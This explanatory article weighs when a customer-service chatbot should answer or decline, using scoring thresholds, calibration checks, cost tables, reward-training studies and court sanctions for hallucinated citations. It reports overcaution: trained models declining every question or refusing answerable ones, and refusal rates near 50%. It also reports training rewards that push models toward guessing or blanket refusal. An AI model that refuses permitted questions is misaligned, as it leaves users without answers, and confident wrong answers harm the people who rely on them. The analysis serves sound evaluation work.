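The airline can't have a person check every reply before a customer reads it, so for most questions the chatbot has to either answer at once or decline and pass the customer to staff. The better choice depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how much harm a wrong one would do.

### The threshold rule

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state their penalty for errors in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, its average score for answering is

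$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Declining scores 0, so answering pays only if this is positive. Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$.

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at $t = 0.5$, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for 0.75, but their formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% likely to be right should answer at a threshold of 0.75, where it gains 0.2 points on average, and decline at 0.9, where it would lose 1 point on average. At $t = 0$, as on most tests, there is no penalty, so guessing is always better than declining.

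Kalai and colleagues think it impractical for a general test to match the penalty to real harm, because the harm differs between applications and users. An operator with a single application can do it. Suppose a refusal costs $r$, mostly in staff time, and a wrong answer costs $w$. Answering then costs $(1-p)w$ on average, which is less than $r$ when

$$p > 1 - \frac{r}{w}$$

If a refusal costs the airline $5, the thresholds are:

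| Cost of a wrong answer | Threshold | Equivalent penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0% | 0 |
| $10 | 50% | 1 |
| $20 | 75% | 3 |
| $50 | 90% | 9 |

The airline can set different thresholds for different topics. A wrong answer about lounge opening hours may cost $5, so the chatbot should always answer those questions. A wrong answer about visa rules may cost $500, which raises the threshold to 99%.

### Checking whether the confidence is right

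The rule depends on $p$, which the operator can only estimate, for example from the model's stated confidence or the agreement between several runs. Suppose the threshold is 90% and the chatbot reports 95% confidence on a group of questions that it gets right only 70% of the time. It will answer them and lose an average of 2 points per question. Underconfidence also lowers the score. If the chatbot reports 80% confidence on questions that it would get right 95% of the time, it will decline them and miss an average gain of half a point per question.

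To check for this, the airline can make the chatbot answer every question in a test set, even those it would normally decline, and group the answers by reported confidence. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| Reported confidence | Questions | Right | Average score at a penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 400 | 97% | +0.7 |
| 90% to 95% | 200 | 80% | −1.0 |
| 70% to 90% | 200 | 65% | −2.5 |
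| Below 70% | 200 | 40% | −5.0 |

This chatbot is overconfident, but the airline can still use its estimates by letting it answer only when its reported confidence is at least 95%. The overconfidence in the second row is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% interval for 160 right answers out of 200 is 74% to 85%.

Moving the cutoff helps only if more confident answers are more often right. In Bahuguna's experiment, the answers on which Llama's samples agreed most were right less often than its average answer, so raising a cutoff based on agreement would have made the remaining answers less accurate.

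Kalai and colleagues also describe a check that doesn't require the chatbot to report its confidence. The tester asks the same questions with different confidence thresholds stated in the prompt, then compares the numbers of right and wrong answers. Suppose the chatbot answers 500 questions at a threshold of 0.9 and 650 at 0.75. It should have a 75% to 90% chance of being right on each of the extra 150, so about 113 to 135 of those answers should be correct. If only 80 are, the chatbot is overconfident. If it answers the same questions at every threshold, the instruction has no effect.

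### Rewarding a model for declining

Reinforcement learning can train a model to follow a version of the threshold rule, but the training can go badly wrong. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (April 2026) trained two small open models on 19,200 short factual questions. When right answers earned 1 point and everything else earned 0, Llama 3.1 8B soon stopped declining altogether. When a right answer earned 1, declining earned 0 and a wrong answer earned −1, which is the threshold rule at $t = 0.5$, the model declined far too often. With the smallest training batches, it ended up declining every question.

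This happens because the model writes a group of answers to each question, and the training algorithm makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose a group contains six wrong answers and two refusals. The average is −0.75, so both refusals are above average and become more likely. Early in training, groups like this outnumber those that contain both a right answer and a refusal. Once every answer in every group is a refusal, all the scores are equal and learning stops.

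In KARL, right answers earn 1 point and wrong answers lose 1. A refusal earns 1 point if none of the answers in the group of sampled answers is right, and loses 1 otherwise. In the first stage of training, half the data use the plain right-or-wrong reward, so that the model doesn't start refusing too early. In the second stage, all the data use the group-based reward.

The table shows Llama's results on new questions of the same kind. The last two columns, in points per 100 questions, are calculated by applying the threshold rule to the published figures.

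| Training | Right | Declined | Wrong | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt to decline if unsure | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 | −127.2 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 12.6 | −74.8 |
| Fixed reward of 1, 0 or −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 | −7.4 |

KARL ranks first on Gao and colleagues' reliability score, but the best method for an operator depends on the cost of errors. If a refusal costs $5, KARL is the cheapest of the four methods when a wrong answer costs between about $7.50 and $12.50. The right-or-wrong reward is cheaper below that range, and the fixed reward is cheaper above it. At a penalty of 3, even the fixed reward barely beats a system that declines every question and scores 0. The tested models were small and answered from memory, so a current model with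 the right documents should do much better.

The fixed reward also reduced performance on other tasks. Llama's accuracy fell from 55.8% to 39.0% on biomedical questions and from 64.3% to 53.4% on a set of reasoning problems. With KARL, its accuracy was 57.7% and 62.5%, respectively. Qwen2.5 7B, trained with the fixed reward, declined to answer 83.0% of the factual questions and got only 11.9% right, about half as many as before training.

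Training can also get stuck at the other extreme, where the model always answers. When Gao and colleagues used only the right-or-wrong reward in the first stage, Llama stopped declining to answer. It didn't start again in the second stage because it no longer produced any refusals to reward.

KARL's reward has its own weakness, because it treats a question as answerable if the model gets it right even once. A model that is right 10% of the time will give at least one right answer in 57% of groups of eight attempts, and in those groups a refusal scores as badly as a wrong answer. This encourages guessing, which may partly explain why 16.7% of the answers were still wrong.

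### An instruction, a gate and too many refusals

A check outside the model is easier to adjust than training. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combined an instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient with a gate, meaning software that blocks weakly supported answers. The gate calculates

$$S = 1 - \frac{A+P+C}{3}$$

where $A$ is the agreement among three answers, $P$ is the similarity between the answers to the original question and a rephrased one, and $C$ is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied text. It blocks the answer if $S$ is above 0.55.

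Hintsanen tested models on 50 questions, ten each of five kinds. With both the instruction and the gate, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o made no false claims, but each refused one of the ten answerable questions. With so few questions, the true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. The instruction caused these refusals, since the gate alone let through every answerable question.

The gate failed when two sources contradicted each other. Used alone, it let both models answer 70% of these questions, although they should have declined. The models picked one source and repeated its claim consistently, in words that appeared in the text. An answer with the lowest values among these failures ($A = 0.67$, $P = 0.46$ and $C = 0.26$) has an $S$ of 0.54, which just passes. An airline with two versions of a fare rule in its search index could have the same problem.

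For the two stronger models, the instruction worked as well without the gate. The gate mattered more for the older GPT-3.5-turbo. When Hintsanen gave that model 100 questions with no supporting text, it declined 62 with the instruction alone and all 100 with the gate. But this test counted every answer as a hallucination, even a true one. $C$ is zero without supporting text, so the gate would probably also block many correct answers that the model could give from memory.

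Some models decline a great deal without any special training or gate by the operator. Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, asked 25 models for short overviews of randomly chosen people, places and things, each including three particular facts. For the actor Robin Williams, these were his occupation, his place of birth and his children. Five of the models, all from 2025, show how much refusal rates varied:

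| Model | Declined | Answers given that didn't match the subject |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 55.9% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 49.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5 | 10.1% | 8.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3% | 10.8% |

A high refusal rate doesn't guarantee that the remaining answers are reliable. GPT-oss-20B declined more than half the questions, and about half of the answers it did give were off topic.

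Robertson and colleagues consider refusal rates of around 50% excessive, but the rates don't show how many refusals were mistakes. The test awards one point for declining and one for each correct fact, so a model scores higher by declining when it would average fewer than one correct fact out of three. To measure over-refusal, a tester can ask the declined questions again, require an answer and count how many answers are correct. If the share correct is above the operator's threshold, the model is declining too often. The same check would be useful for vision-language models trained to decline, which also refused some valid images.

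### Pricing a thousand questions

Suppose the airline expects 1,000 questions and each refusal costs $5. A single call costs $0.02 per question and gives 150 wrong answers. Answering only when three runs agree costs $0.06 per question and gives 30 wrong answers and 400 refusals. If a wrong answer costs $w$, the total costs are equal when

$$20 + 150w = 60 + 400 \times 5 + 30w$$

This gives $w = 17$, so the filter is worthwhile if a wrong answer costs more than $17. The last column adds the option of having staff answer everything, assuming for simplicity that they make no mistakes:

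| Cost of a wrong answer | Single call | Three runs must agree | Staff answer everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $770 | $2,210 | $5,000 |
| $17 | $2,570 | $2,570 | $5,000 |
| $50 | $7,520 | $3,560 | $5,000 |

If each error costs the airline $5, it should use the single call, and if each costs $50, it should use the filter. Above $98 per error, it should leave these questions to staff, because the filter's 30 remaining errors would cost more than the work it saves.

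The threshold rule gives nearly the same break-even point. If the single call is one of the three runs, it gives the same answer as the filter on the 600 questions where all three agree. On the other 400, it is right 280 times, or 70%. Under the threshold rule, withholding answers that are 70% likely to be right saves money when a wrong answer costs more than $16.67. The extra model calls account for the 33-cent difference between the two break-even points.

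Calls are so cheap in this example that the break-even point depends almost entirely on the cost of a refusal. If waiting for a member of staff annoys customers enough to add $3 to that cost, the break-even point rises from $17 to $27. If a more helpful refusal cuts the cost to $2, the break-even point falls to $7. Robertson and colleagues recommend that when models decline to answer, they tell users where to find the information. For the airline, this could be a link to the relevant fare rules.

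Staff could also check the 600 answers that pass the filter before customers see them, which would cost $1,200 at $2 each. If they caught 20 of the 30 errors, this would save money only if a wrong answer cost more than $60, before counting the delay. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) notes that double-checking can use up the time AI tools save. It also cites research in which service workers skipped such checks mainly because nobody was watching for the errors, so staff may catch fewer than 20.

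### What invented citations have cost in court

In December 2025, Oregon's Court of Appeals set penalties for hallucinations of $500 per false citation and $1,000 per false quotation or legal claim. It ordered the lawyer in *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC* to pay $2,000 (Lagesen, 2025).

A federal judge in Oregon used these amounts nine days later in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over a winery. The plaintiffs' lawyers had filed three briefs with 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. *Oregon AI Sanction*, by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, breaks the $110,204.38 total into a $15,500 fine and $94,704.38 that the two lawyers had to pay towards the other side's legal fees. The judge also permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims. The plaintiffs had sought $12 million, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2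 lawyers for AI errors*.

The lead lawyer had made things worse by deleting the fake cases but keeping the legal claims they were meant to support, which the judge called a "coverup". By contrast, NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes an Oregon law firm that promptly admitted to two fake citations and took steps that satisfied the court. The consequences of an error therefore depend partly on how the people responsible correct it.

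The judge added the legal fees because a fixed penalty might not deter anyone: "Attorneys weigh risks and rewards for a living." Suppose skipping a check saves a lawyer $200 and a fake citation costs $500 if the court notices. Skipping the check then saves money on average if the chance of being caught with a fake is below 40%.

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public tracker by the researcher Damien Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. It had 1,455 cases worldwide on 17 May 2026. On 23 November, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported that it had 2,334.

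In *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) reports 1,598 US cases by June 2026. That is probably the worldwide total, because Vaquill counted only 1,492 US cases in the tracker in October. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers.

The number of new cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 so far when Robert wrote. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. More careful checking by lawyers could also have contributed, and the latest counts may rise as more decisions come to light. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the tracker, because we don't know how many filings used AI or how many fake citations went unnoticed.

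The tracker gives a dollar penalty for 158 US cases involving lawyers, and the median is $3,000. If an invented citation costs a lawyer that much and looking it up costs $5, relying on it unchecked is worthwhile only if it is at least 99.8% likely to be real. Even if only one invented citation in ten leads to a penalty, the threshold is 98.3%, without counting the harm to the client. Showing that a model meets the 99.8% threshold would take about 1,800 checked citations in a row without an error, so it is simpler to check every citation before filing.

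A notice from the Oregon Judicial Department requires anyone who uses generative AI for a filing to verify that every cited case exists, that every quotation appears in the case cited, and that every paraphrase is a reasonable reading of it. The last check takes the longest, but it may catch the most errors. In the Colombian law test, citations to real laws that didn't support the claim were about 28 times as common as citations to laws that didn't exist.
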